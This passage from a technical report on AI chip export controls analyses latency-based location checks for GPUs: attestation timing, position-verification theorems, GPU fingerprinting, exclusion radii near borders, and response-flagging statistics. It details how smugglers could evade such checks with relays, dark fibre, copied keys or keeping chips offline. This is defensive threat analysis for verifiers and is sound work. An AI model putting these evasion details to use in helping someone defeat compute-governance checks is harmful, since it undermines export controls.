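| Complete attestation, Nvidia H200 with Intel CPUs | 1,161 ms | 174,000 km |
| Signed report from an AMD CPU's security processor | under 7 ms | up to 1,050 km |
| Signed report from a virtual security module | 4 ms | 600 km |
| Short reply over a protected session | 0.415 ms | 62 km |
| The same reply without protection | 0.063 ms | 9 km |

If the GPU could reply in under half a millisecond, a verifier who did not subtract that time from the round trip would overestimate the chip's maximum distance by only a few tens of kilometres.

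The owner's host computer must not learn the temporary key, but existing confidential computing does not ensure this. According to Intel, the CPU's protected environment establishes trust in the GPU and manages the secure channel between the two. Both ends of a secure channel hold a key, so the CPU could use its key to answer a timed challenge without the GPU. For a location check, the secure channel must instead run between the GPU and the landmark, with the host relaying messages it cannot read. SPDM's key exchange could serve as a model. It took 13.5 ms in the benchmark, which does not affect the measurement if the exchange happens before timing starts.

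The GPU's firmware would therefore have to agree on a key with an outside server, answer a challenge at once even while the GPU is busy with other work, and afterwards sign the record together with its measurements. The owner's software can't do this, because the owner could then get at the temporary key. IAPS says that chip designers would have to build the protocol into their firmware. Scher and Thiergart mention another option, a second processor installed alongside the chip. The check would then locate the second processor, so the owner must not be able to separate the two.

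### Why more landmarks cannot expose a copied key

A verifier cannot rely on timing replies from several directions at once to detect a copied key. *Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proved that no protocol based on ordinary messages and their timing can verify a device's location if several colluding devices know everything an honest prover would know.

Suppose two verifiers are on a line, with West at kilometre 0 and East at kilometre 1,500, and the prover claims to be at kilometre 600. Signals travel at 300 km per millisecond, and calculations take no time. East sends its challenge at 0 ms and West sends its own at 1 ms, so both reach kilometre 600 at 3 ms. The correct reply depends on both challenges. An honest prover there calculates the reply when they arrive and sends it in both directions, so it reaches West at 5 ms and East at 6 ms.

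Now suppose that nobody is at kilometre 600, but that there is one device at kilometre 450 and another at kilometre 750. Each receives the challenge from its own side at 2.5 ms and passes it to the other. The challenges take 1 ms to cover the 300 km between the devices, so both devices have both challenges at 3.5 ms. That is 0.5 ms later than the honest prover would have had them, but each device's reply also takes 0.5 ms less to reach its verifier, so it arrives exactly when the honest prover's would.

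| Event | Honest prover | Two colluding devices |
|---|---|---|
| Both challenges known | 3 ms | 3.5 ms |
| Reply reaches West | 5 ms | 5 ms |
| Reply reaches East | 6 ms | 6 ms |

West and East receive the right answers at the right times, so they cannot tell the two cases apart. More rounds of questions don't help, because each device can carry out every step of the honest prover's part half a millisecond late. The same reasoning works in two or three dimensions, with at most one device for each verifier, placed on a small sphere around the claimed location. The straight line between two points on the sphere is never longer than the route through its centre, so the devices can always exchange messages in time. The result holds even if the colluders have only ordinary computing power and the verifiers' is unlimited.

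The prover in the original theorem has no secret, because the aim was to use its location as its only credential. Adding a secret key makes no difference if both devices have a copy, but if only the eastern device has it, the attack fails. That device receives West's challenge at 3.5 ms, and its reply takes 2.5 ms to travel the 750 km back to West, so it arrives at 6 ms, 1 ms too late.

Distance bounds still hold under the theorem. West measured a round trip of 4 ms, so a device with the key was within 600 km. But West and East cannot conclude that the same device was inside both circles. *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the timing still confines the colluders to an ellipsoid, an elongated region that surrounds both verifiers.

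A smuggler has an easier task than the colluders in the theorem. The verifier only wants to know whether the key's holder is outside the forbidden country, so one device in a permitted country with a copy of the key is enough. Extra landmarks would only confirm that device's location.

### Two ways around the theorem

Chandran and colleagues mention that verifiers can avoid the problem by giving each prover tamper-proof, unclonable hardware that contains a secret. Every scheme for AI chips that uses a device key takes this approach.

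Their own solution assumes that the colluders have limited storage. On the same line, West broadcasts a very long string of random bits, and East sends a short key that determines which of those bits to read. The two signals meet at the claimed place, where a device can read the right bits as they pass and send the answer to West. A colluder nearer to West receives the string before the key, so it can't tell which bits it will need and would have to store most of them. A colluder on the far side receives both, but its answer reaches West too late. The protocol is secure against any number of colluders if their total storage is smaller than a set fraction of the randomness in the string. A version with four verifiers works in three dimensions.

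*Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010) calls this assumption relatively hard to justify in practice. *Position-Based Cryptography And Multiparty Communication Complexity* (2017) adds that the proofs need another strong restriction, that the adversary cannot calculate anything that depends jointly on several of its inputs. The first assumption looks especially weak for AI data centres. A landmark sending 100 gigabits per second would produce 12.5 gigabytes each second, which an ordinary server can store for a long time. Internet routers also queue packets, so the string and the key would not meet at a chosen place and moment.

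Quantum position verification uses particles whose state nobody can copy, so colluders cannot each keep the whole challenge. It is not unconditionally secure, because if messages can arrive at only a limited number of moments, colluders who share enough entangled particles in advance can pass any such protocol. Kavuri and colleagues tested a version with verifiers 195 metres apart. Over 335 runs, they confined the prover to a stretch 2.47 times shorter than the best classical protocol could, although their security analysis covers only opponents with very little entanglement. *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States* (Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues, 2026) presents another protocol, tested in an optical experiment. The newest theoretical result is in *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification* (Behera and Goyal, 2026). In this protocol, the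 verifiers ask for a stored particle back at a random moment, so colluders have to use up entanglement at every moment when the request might come. No finite supply is enough if time is perfectly continuous, but with real clocks, the supply they need grows with the number of moments the clock can distinguish. The proof assumes that the colluders exchange only ordinary messages during the protocol. An AI chip would need quantum equipment to take part, so these protocols do not work with chips in use today.

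### Whether the key stays in the chip

Researchers with physical access have defeated some commercial trusted hardware. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) cites a 2025 white paper in which Nvidia says it did not design its confidential computing to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. This limit is reasonable for the original purpose, because a cloud customer mainly fears remote intruders and curious administrators, and the cloud company has a reputation to protect. A smuggler, however, owns the chip and can work on it in private for as long as necessary.

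If Nvidia learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke the certificate, and verifiers already check for revocation. But a copied key produces the same signatures as the original, so the replies themselves would not reveal the leak. Landmarks could detect replies signed with the same key coming from two distant places at almost the same time, but the owner can avoid this by keeping the smuggled chip offline. A firmware update may fix a software vulnerability, but it cannot fix a flaw in the silicon of chips already sold.

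How much this matters depends on what it costs to extract the key from each chip. Each GPU has its own key, so a smuggler with a thousand GPUs would need to extract a thousand keys. The extraction also has to leave the chips working, since they are what the smuggler wants. Slow, delicate laboratory work on every chip might cost more than the smuggled chips are worth. A flaw that let ordinary software read the key would be much worse, because the owner could exploit it on every chip at almost no extra cost.

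Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governments should expect hardware to show when someone has tampered with it, not to be impossible to break into. Ansari compares this standard to the International Atomic Energy Agency's verification work. It would make tampering riskier for an opponent who wants to stay hidden. But a landmark cannot detect a broken seal over the internet, so this standard brings back the inspections that remote checks were supposed to reduce.

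Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger version, in which a secure enclosure surrounds the chip and an added processor destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They estimate that engineers could design and test one form of it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They caution that until something like it exists, current chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

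### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves even between GPUs of the same model, so that there is no key to steal. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) had already told nominally identical GPUs apart by tiny variations in the speed of their processing units. It did this from a web page, as a way to track users.

In Tee and Happel's design, a program runs on all of the GPU's processing units at once. In each round, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) on each unit races to read a shared counter and raise it by one. The number each thread reads shows when it reached the counter relative to the others. This order varies from one GPU to another, and the numbers from many rounds form a fingerprint of the GPU.

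An attacker could easily record a single fixed fingerprint and send it again later. The verifier therefore supplies a seed, a number that determines which thread takes part in each round and how long it waits before joining the race. A different seed gives a different fingerprint. Before a GPU is sold, the verifier runs the program on it with many secret seeds and stores the results. To check the GPU later, the verifier sends it one of those seeds that it has not used in an earlier check, and compares the answer with the stored result.

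The researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs through a cloud service and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and tested whether the other two matched the right GPU. A single run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised the accuracy to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. In a separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, fingerprints from different seeds were clearly distinct.

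This is a promising result from a small sample. The test involved picking the closest match among 24 known GPUs, while a real verifier would have to pick out one chip among perhaps millions and also reject chips it had never registered. At an error rate of 1.2%, one round of checks on a million chips would misidentify about 12,000. Tee and Happel say they still need to test more GPUs and seeds, and to find out whether the fingerprint survives transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use.

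Registration would also take about 100 minutes per chip if the verifier wanted a fresh seed every week for five years, since each of the 260 seeds needs eight runs of 2.9 seconds. Registration has to happen while a trusted party has the chip, so chips that owners already have would be hard to include. The verifier must also keep the stored fingerprints secret, because anyone who obtained them could answer without the chip.

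The program's running time is a more serious obstacle for a location check. In 2.9 seconds, light in a vacuum could travel 435,000 km and back, so the verifier would have to subtract nearly all of the running time, which creates the same danger as with signatures. An owner who made the program run 1.4% faster would gain about 40 ms. That would be enough to hide the move to Shanghai, because the average round trips from Osaka to Shanghai and from Osaka to Tokyo differ by 39 ms. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an opponent might optimise the program or run the chip at a higher clock speed.

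The verifier could instead time a short message and use the fingerprint only to identify the chip, but a key is the usual way to tie that message to the chip.

An opponent might also learn to predict a GPU's fingerprints well enough to answer without the GPU. Tee and Happel cannot rule this out, because they developed the program by trial and error, without understanding in detail how the chip works. They recommend repeated attempts to break the method, preferably with help from people who do know how the chips work. They also recommend developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an opponent who had defeated all the known ones could not be sure of passing the next check.

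## How much room proxies, relays and fast links leave for evasion

As long as the secret key stays inside the chip, only the chip can sign a challenge. An owner who has moved the chip must relay each challenge to it and return the signature to the landmark within the time limit. How far away the chip can be depends on that limit and the speed of the owner's link.

### Why an ordinary proxy fails

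Suppose an owner registers a chip in Osaka, runs it in Shanghai, and sends its traffic through a proxy or VPN in Osaka. An address lookup would then place the chip in Osaka. But unless the proxy has a copy of the chip's key, it cannot sign the challenge and has to forward it to Shanghai, about 1,360 km away, and wait for the answer. The round trip would take 9.1 ms even at the speed of light in a vacuum, and it takes about 48 ms on average over the ordinary internet.

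IAPS concludes that VPNs and proxies usually add delay, so they don't help the owner pass the check. A detour is occasionally faster than the default route, as between some of Google's cloud regions, but no route is shorter than the straight line from the landmark to the chip. A relay near the landmark can therefore succeed only if its link to the distant chip is fast enough and the time limit is long enough.

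### The exclusion radius

The verifier needs a threshold, the longest RTT that still counts as a pass, and it has to be high enough for honest chips. Let *x* be the straight-line distance in kilometres from the landmark to an honest chip, and *s* the path stretch, so that the cable is *sx* km long. Light in fibre covers 200 km per millisecond, so the round trip takes 2*sx*/200 ms. Routers, queues and the chip's own processing add another *d* ms. The threshold *T* must therefore be at least:

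*T* = *sx*/100 + *d*

A cheater doesn't have to use a route as slow as the honest chip's. In the worst case, the cheater has a perfectly straight link at the speed of light in a vacuum, and equipment that adds no delay. Each millisecond of RTT then covers 150 km, so the cheater's chip can be up to 150*T* km from the landmark. This distance is the exclusion radius, beyond which no device can pass the threshold over any link. Substituting the lowest workable threshold gives:

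*R* = 1.5*sx* + 150*d*

If the landmark is 50 km from the honest chip, the path stretch is 1.5 and the other delay is 1 ms, the threshold has to be 1.75 ms. The exclusion radius is then about 260 km, more than five times the honest chip's distance. The table repeats the calculation for landmarks 10 km away (assumed for the same city) and 500 km away.

| Landmark's distance from the honest chip | Round trip through the cable | Other delay | Threshold | Exclusion radius |
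|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.15 ms | 1 ms | 1.15 ms | 173 km |
| 50 km | 0.75 ms | 1 ms | 1.75 ms | 263 km |
| 500 km | 7.5 ms | 1 ms | 8.5 ms | 1,275 km |

For the landmark in the same city, 150 km of the 173 km radius comes from the 1 ms of other delay. Cutting that delay by 0.1 ms shrinks the radius by 15 km, while moving the landmark a kilometre closer shrinks it by 2.25 km. For a landmark 500 km away, the cable accounts for almost all of the radius.

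The 1 ms value is an assumption, though measured times between nearby machines are similar. The two neighbouring data centres in Paris exchanged messages in 0.668 ms, which corresponds to an exclusion radius of 100 km, but neither machine had to compute a signature.

The formula is pessimistic in that a cheater cannot avoid every delay that affects an honest chip. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a design that puts a mobile-network radio inside the chip's package. A 5G base station at each approved site serves as the landmark. If an owner moves the chip and relays its traffic back over fibre, the traffic still has to pass through the genuine base station, with the same radio delays. To go undetected, the relay can add no more delay than the difference between the threshold and the fastest honest reply. At fibre speed, each millisecond of that difference lets the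 owner move the chip about 100 km.

In their simulation, the fastest honest reply took 3.11 ms and the threshold was 5.72 ms. The difference of about 2.6 ms would hide a fibre relay of 260 km, or about 390 km if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The match with the 260 km in the earlier example is a coincidence. When the researchers added relays to the simulation, the verifier rejected 27% of replies at 150 km, 99% at 250 km and all of them from 300 km. They call the formula an empirical estimate, not a security guarantee, because the fastest reply time and the threshold both come from a finite sample.

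Ordinary 5G did far worse because the timing of honest replies varies so much. Any variable delay can mask a relay, even if the average delay is well known. The chip could transmit only once every 10 ms, so a reply that a relay had delayed often still went out in the same slot. The verifier rejected only 0.4% of replies from 1,000 km away.

### Four borders

A check can exclude forbidden territory only if the nearest part of that territory is farther from the landmark than the exclusion radius. The table below applies this test to IAPS's three pairs of nearby places and to northern Vietnam. The centre of Hanoi is about 135 km from the Chinese border, as calculated from a map. Kuala Lumpur and Singapore are both permitted destinations, so the purpose of a check there would be to detect an undeclared move.

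The table uses the same three landmark positions. A landmark outside the chip's city could be on either side of the city, so "no" means the check fails even if the landmark is on the side away from the territory the check is meant to rule out.

| Chip's city and place to exclude | Distance | Highest safe threshold for a landmark in the city | Landmark in the city | Landmark 50 km away | Landmark 500 km away |
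|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdansk, Kaliningrad | about 100 km | 0.67 ms | No | No | No |
| Hanoi, Chinese border | about 135 km | 0.9 ms | No | No | No |
| Kuala Lumpur, Singapore | about 300 km | 2 ms | Yes | Only from the far side | No |
| Seoul, Qingdao | about 600 km | 4 ms | Yes | Yes | No |

Distances between cities can make the check look stronger than it is, because forbidden territory may begin well before the city. Russian territory starts about 65 km from Gdansk, on a narrow spit in the Baltic. The part of China nearest to Seoul is around the mouth of the Yalu River, about 350 km away and closer than Qingdao. A landmark in Seoul or 50 km from it could still exclude China, but North Korea is only about 40 km from the city centre. To exclude North Korea using the speed-of-light limit alone, the round-trip threshold would have to be below 0.27 ms.

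A verifier might accept a weaker argument about North Korea, based on how few connections the country has to the global internet. In its Tokyo example, IAPS thought it extremely unlikely for this reason that a North Korean chip could reach Osaka in under 5 ms. This argument would not work for Kaliningrad or southern China.

Moving the landmark away from the border doesn't help. With a path stretch of 1.5, each kilometre moved adds 2.25 km to the exclusion radius but at most 1 km to the landmark's distance from the border. Even with a perfectly straight cable, each kilometre would add 1.5 km to the radius. IAPS therefore recommends placing landmarks more densely near restricted countries, especially in South Korea and Taiwan.

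With a landmark in Hanoi, a cheating chip could be at most 173 km away, so only the part of China within about 40 km of the border is in range. Nanning, the regional capital across the border, is about 320 km from Hanoi, well out of range. The remaining risk is a data centre near the border with an exceptionally fast link to Hanoi.

### What dark fibre gains

Dark fibre is leased optical fibre that carries only the lessee's traffic, so it avoids the internet's shared routers and congestion, but light travels no faster through it than through other fibre. The table shows how far from the landmark a cheating operator's chip could be over different links if the equipment at both ends added no delay. The first column of distances uses the median internet path, on which data takes 3.1 times as long as light would in a vacuum.

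| Threshold | Median internet path | Dark fibre, path stretch 1.5 | Perfectly straight dark fibre | Straight link at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 ms | 56 km | 77 km | 115 km | 173 km |
| 1.75 ms | 85 km | 117 km | 175 km | 263 km |
| 8.5 ms | 411 km | 567 km | 850 km | 1,275 km |

Gdansk is a borderline case even with ordinary optical fibre. With a landmark in the city and a threshold of 1.15 ms, dark fibre with a path stretch of 1.5 would reach only the edge of Russian territory. The centre of Kaliningrad is about 125 km from Gdansk, just beyond the reach of a perfectly straight fibre but within reach of a vacuum-speed link.

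Over longer distances, dark fibre saves much more time but may still be too slow to evade the check. A straight fibre would cut the round trip from Osaka to Shanghai from 48 ms to under 14 ms. The Osaka landmark needs a threshold of about 9.4 ms to exclude all of China at fibre speed, so the Shanghai chip would still fail.

Statistical methods are more vulnerable to fast links than physical bounds are, because a chip on dark fibre can be far outside a circle calibrated on ordinary connections. IAPS adds that if most landmarks are on one side of the chip, faster replies would probably pull the estimated position towards them. Faster replies would also shrink the estimated area, so the verifier would be more confident in the wrong location.

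Researchers have mostly assumed that this problem does not arise. IAPS cites a 2013 paper on locating cloud data, in which Gondree and Peterson acknowledged that their method relied on sites not having a private network much better than the internet, and that providers could undermine it by renting dark fibre. IAPS found no published calculation of how far such links could shift a location estimate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, published in September 2026, still lists dark fibre as a way to make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

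The cost of renting dark fibre is unlikely to stop a large smuggler. IAPS estimates that a single strand rents for $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Kaliningrad and Gdansk. The estimate is rough and prices vary by region, but even the upper figure comes to $1.4 million a year, less than 0.3% of the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants diverted. Challenges and signatures are short messages, so one strand could serve a whole data centre, whereas extracting keys would require work on every chip.

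IAPS thinks that using media that carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum would take much more effort than using dark fibre, and might not work at all because of the conversion delays at each end. It doesn't estimate the price. A verifier who uses the exclusion radius is therefore guarding against a link that few opponents could build, and honest owners near borders fail more checks as a result.

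### Smugglers and states

IAPS argues that location checks would deter smugglers because they would have to keep up the deception at every check, and one miscalculation or broken link could expose it. A registry makes deception harder because a chip must appear near its declared site, not just somewhere permitted. The smuggler must therefore buy chips that someone has registered close to where they will operate. A chip registered in Vancouver could not pass a check from Shanghai over any link, because the cities are about 9,000 km apart and light needs 60 ms for the round trip. A sudden registration of thousands of chips in a border city would also attract attention.

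O'Gara and colleagues propose taking many measurements from many landmarks, so that an opponent would struggle to make them all agree on a false location. This works well against someone who has to adjust the delay to each landmark separately, but less well against a relay at the declared site. The relay's private link adds the same delay to every measurement, so the results look like those from an honest site with a slow local connection. The landmark closest to the declared site is the most useful against a relay because it has the lowest threshold.

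A state could overcome the practical difficulties. It may control the telecommunications companies on its side of the border, and it can choose where to build. IAPS notes that many potential opponents probably already have dark fibre, which would make the extra cost negligible. An occasional failed check would matter little if nobody would prosecute the state's officials.

A state can buy a faster link, but it can't shorten the distance to the landmark. If the key is secure and the landmarks are trustworthy, the state can cheat only from inside the exclusion radius. A landmark in Seoul with a 1.15 ms threshold would exclude every site in China, regardless of who owned the link. The check can't give that assurance near Hanoi or Gdansk, where the verifier needs either a lower threshold or other evidence.

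### Route traces and provider records

IAPS suggests looking for that other evidence in the network. A verifier can run a traceroute, which lists the routers a message passes through, and compare the route with the claimed location. It can also consult internet providers and the operators of the exchange points where their networks meet.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* used records of this kind to check the location of a rented GPU that its provider said was in Sofia. The researchers first timed messages to 30 measuring devices at known positions. The smallest circle this gave for the GPU's possible location had a radius of 3,168 km, so timing could not rule out Reykjavik. Network records resolved the ambiguity by showing that the traffic came from a Bulgarian provider.

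That is good evidence about an honest provider, but a relay in Sofia would have produced the same records. A trace shows the route as far as the relay, and the owner decides what an outsider can see of the private network beyond it. The method would catch careless cheats, such as an owner whose traffic visibly passed through a forbidden country.

Providers' own records might also reveal that the chip's owner leases a line across the border. Many companies lease such lines for ordinary business, so a lease would justify an inspection but wouldn't prove evasion. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that a provider could collude with the chip's owner. IAPS leaves open whether a verifier can reliably detect dark fibre.

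### Closer landmarks

The researchers who rented GPUs also showed how much a nearby landmark can tighten the bound. They timed an Nvidia B200 from 169 RIPE Atlas devices. After they discarded one device with an impossible result, the nearest remaining device received a reply in 0.79 ms, which put the machine within 79 km of that device, assuming signals travelled at fibre speed. For an older V100, the nearest reliable device was farther away, and the smallest circle had a radius of 298 km. At vacuum speed, the radii would be about 119 and 447 km. The replies were ordinary ones from the host machines, and the GPUs did not sign them.

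Closer landmarks would cost more, since the verifier would need several in each city of interest. IAPS estimated that a basic worldwide system would cost under $1 million for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods* gives $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network, and both figures are small compared with the value of the chips.

Security is a bigger concern than cost. A landmark near a hostile border is easier for the hostile state's agents to reach, and they might attack it physically or over the network. IAPS cites a 2021 study by Jiang and colleagues in which an opponent who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. If a single landmark confirms that a chip is in Gdansk, an opponent who controls that landmark can fake the location without a fast link.

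### A verifier inside the data centre

The closest possible landmark is in the same building as the chip. The cable then adds almost no delay, and the exclusion radius depends on how quickly the chip and the local network respond. If they took 0.1 ms, the radius would be about 15 km, small enough for a landmark in Gdansk to rule out Russian territory and for one in Seoul to rule out North Korea. Showing that the chip was in the same building would require a delay of about a microsecond, which corresponds to a radius of 150 metres.

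Current hardware may not be fast enough. The protected reply in the SPDM benchmark took 0.415 ms, equivalent to 62 km, although the device was not a GPU. Rajaraman and colleagues assume that a purpose-built circuit could encrypt the reply in about 10 microseconds, equivalent to 1.5 km. Their radio connection takes far longer, so the 2.6 ms gap remains even with their base station at the site.

An on-site landmark measures the distance from itself to the chip, so the verifier also has to know where the landmark is. An owner could move the landmark and the chips together from Osaka to Shanghai, and the replies would be just as quick. Timing the landmark from outside the site would bring back the larger exclusion radius. The verifier would therefore need to fix the landmark in place and have someone check on it, perhaps with authenticated satellite signals as extra evidence. One landmark could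 serve every chip on the site, so these precautions would cost less than protecting each chip separately.

The landmark would also spend months or years on the owner's premises. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a trusted landmark could be a flexHEG device, a proposed type of hardware that protects a secure processor against tampering. If the landmark were very close to the chip, the measurement could be very precise. The chip could also start the exchange without identifying itself to the landmark, then report only that it was in a permitted area. This would keep the exact site private, but the verifier would have to trust the chip to time the exchange and report the result accurately.

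A tamper-evident case is useful only if an inspector looks at it. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear material with cameras in housings that show signs of tampering. But inspectors can be deceived. According to the indictment in the Super Micro AI chip case, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm while the auditors examined the dummy servers. Inspectors would have to confirm that the landmark was genuine and still in its original place, and that the people showing them round were who they claimed to be.

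Rajaraman and colleagues would instead have a licensed telecommunications carrier or another independent operator, never the chip's owner, run the base station at each approved site. An owner could set up an imitation station elsewhere, so the verifier would check the station named in the chip's reply against the carrier's records. To pass, the owner would then have to relay the traffic through the genuine station, where the timing limit applies.

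The verifier would have to trust the carrier's records and the position of its equipment. That may be reasonable if the carrier is independent, but it is less reasonable if the government that wants the chips also controls the carrier. The researchers have not simulated the check against carrier records, and their timing results come from a simulated cell with one device and no other traffic. They also leave open how to measure normal delays at a site without interference from the owner, who would benefit from making honest replies look slow. The design needs a radio inside the chip's package, so it would not work with chips already in use.

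*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes another kind of on-site device, a gateway that records a cluster's network traffic so that parties who distrust each other can check it later. The gateway does not measure location, but the owner and the verifier would face the same problem of finding hardware they both accept. Owners might object more strongly to it than to a landmark, which only exchanges short messages with the chips.

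Scher and Thiergart argue that strong flexHEG devices, if engineers could make them tamper-resistant enough, would make location checks unnecessary, because authorities could enforce rules on the chips remotely wherever they were.

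## From measurements to a decision about a chip

After each challenge, the verifier has a fast valid reply, a slow valid reply or no reply, and has to decide whether to act. A fast valid reply shows that the chip was within the distance bound when it answered, provided the key is secure and the landmark is honest. The chip could be flown elsewhere the same day, so the verifier has to keep checking.

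A slow reply shows only that the verifier cannot rule out a distant location. The owner may have moved the chip or delayed the reply on purpose, but congestion or a broken cable can cause just as much delay. A firewall, which screens traffic entering a network, can do the same by inspecting the challenge. If the firewall blocks the challenge, the verifier gets no reply, as if the chip were switched off.

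IAPS suggests investigating any sudden increase or decrease in the time messages usually take between a chip and a landmark. But a data centre that changes its internet connection can produce the same effect. The verifier could also time other machines in the same building. A broken cable would probably delay their replies too, whereas smuggling a chip elsewhere would delay only that chip's replies.

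### How many flags are true

Suppose a verifier checks one million chips every day and flags each one that fails. Smugglers have diverted 1,000 of the chips, and these always answer too slowly to pass. The other 999,000 are where they should be, but 0.1% of their checks fail. These figures are illustrative assumptions.

On an average day, the verifier flags all 1,000 diverted chips and 999 chips that weren't diverted, so only about half the flags are correct. The check wrongly flags only one in a thousand undiverted chips, but they outnumber diverted chips 999 to one. The share of correct flags falls quickly if smuggling is rarer or false flags are more common.

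| Diverted chips | Honest checks that fail | False flags per day | True flags per day | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 999 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9,990 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 499,500 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

The last row is close to what IAPS feared for a verifier that assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

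The daily figures understate the burden on owners, because different honest chips fail on different days. At a daily failure rate of 0.1%, an honest chip has a 31% chance of failing at least once in a year. A verifier that acted on every failure would bother the owners of about 306,000 honest chips that year.

One remedy is to flag a chip only after it fails two days in a row. If failures are independent, so that failing today makes a chip no more likely to fail tomorrow, an honest chip has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any two given consecutive days. The verifier would then flag about one honest chip a day along with the 1,000 diverted ones, and 99.9% of its flags would be correct.

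Failures are rarely independent, because a network fault such as a broken cable slows responses from every chip at a site until someone repairs it. Suppose the honest chips are spread over 999 sites with 1,000 chips each, and every failure comes from a fault that slows a whole site for ten days. The average failure rate is still 0.1%, but a chip that fails today will probably fail tomorrow too.

| Failures in a row before a flag | False flags per day if failures are independent | False flags per day with ten-day faults |
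|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 1 | 899 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 799 |
| 11 | practically none | practically none |

When faults last ten days, waiting for a second failure before flagging a chip removes only a tenth of the false flags, while waiting for an eleventh removes nearly all of them. The extra delay matters little because a smuggled chip could be useful for years. But some honest chips have permanently slow connections and will fail however long the verifier waits. For these chips, the verifier needs a closer landmark or a higher threshold, and a higher threshold enlarges the exclusion radius.

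The verifier also can't dismiss failed location checks as a network fault just because many chips fail at once. Smugglers move servers in bulk, so the chips in a diverted shipment would also fail at once.

### Chips that do not answer

The calculation assumed that diverted chips respond to the landmarks, but a smuggler has little reason to let them. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the landmarks for free, whereas deceiving a landmark requires a fast link and a chip close enough to use it. IAPS calls the first blocking a location report and the second spoofing it. If blocking has no consequences, few smugglers would bother with relays or dark fibre.

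Many legally held chips also fail to respond. They may be on a ship, in a warehouse, switched off for repairs, or on a network that the owner keeps isolated from the internet for security. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald point out that a latency check works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network. It cannot detect a diversion between export and installation, when a smuggler would most naturally redirect a shipment.

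Suppose that 5% of honest chips are silent on a given day, and that all 1,000 diverted chips are silent too. The verifier would have about 51,000 silent chips, only about 2% of them diverted. Silence is much weaker evidence of diversion than a slow reply was in the first example. IAPS would still treat it as suspicious, especially when a chip that used to report its location stops doing so. A smuggled chip that has never been online in a permitted country has no such history, so the verifier would also need a deadline for a chip's first reply.

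### Ways to make silence costly

A government could require owners to report when they move, store or disconnect a chip. The American programme for approved foreign data centres already requires them to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Reports would explain most cases in which a chip stops responding for innocent reasons, leaving the verifier fewer to investigate. But a smuggler can file a false report, and "in storage" is an easy lie because it explains months without a response. In November 2026, Singapore was investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. The Bureau of Industry and Security can fine a foreign company for breaking export rules, but criminal cases may depend on extradition.

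A registry makes false reports easier to catch, because the verifier can compare what the seller, the buyer and the data centre each report about the same chip. Scher and Thiergart think a registry is highly feasible and would take less than a year to set up. Factories could register new chips fairly easily, since fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones. Older chips would be harder to register, because millions were already in use in 2024 and the researchers knew of no central record of them. Keeping track of chips resold abroad would also require foreign companies and governments to cooperate.

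Mobile networks use a similar registry for stolen phones. Each phone sends its identification number when it tries to join a network, which refuses the connection if the number is on a blocklist. IAPS cites this as a familiar example of a device proving its identity remotely. AI chips have no equivalent check because they can run without permission from any outside network.

The verifier could instead pick chips at random and demand to see them. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit data centres and look for a random sample of the registered chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the agency choose serial numbers from the registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Unlike a latency check, this works for a chip that is switched off or in a warehouse.

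The agency needs far fewer requests to find a diverted chip when it samples from a suspected owner's chips than when it samples from everyone's. If 1,000 chips out of a million have been diverted, the agency would need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. If a single buyer has diverted half of its chips, five requests to that buyer would give a 97% chance.

Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In a study they cite of 1,056 Nvidia processors, about 0.45% needed replacing each year. They say that return requests would add only a small fraction to this rate, but 3,000 requests a year across a million chips would add two-thirds. Those requests would still affect only 0.3% of the chips each year, and the agency could lend replacements, as they suggest.

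Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a chip carrying another chip's serial number. A two-day deadline might leave enough time to fly a chip back from China, but a late courier could make an honest owner miss a shorter one. Avellar and Grunewald would require established shipping companies, which makes it harder to send the chip from the wrong country, and would start in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

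The strictest remedy is an operating licence that expires unless the chip passes a check. A smuggler could no longer benefit from keeping a chip disconnected, because it would soon stop working. IAPS compares this to printer cartridges that work only in the region where the maker sold them. It also mentions a milder version, in which a chip that doesn't pass the check keeps running but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. This would make the chip less useful in a large cluster, but an honest owner could still use it.

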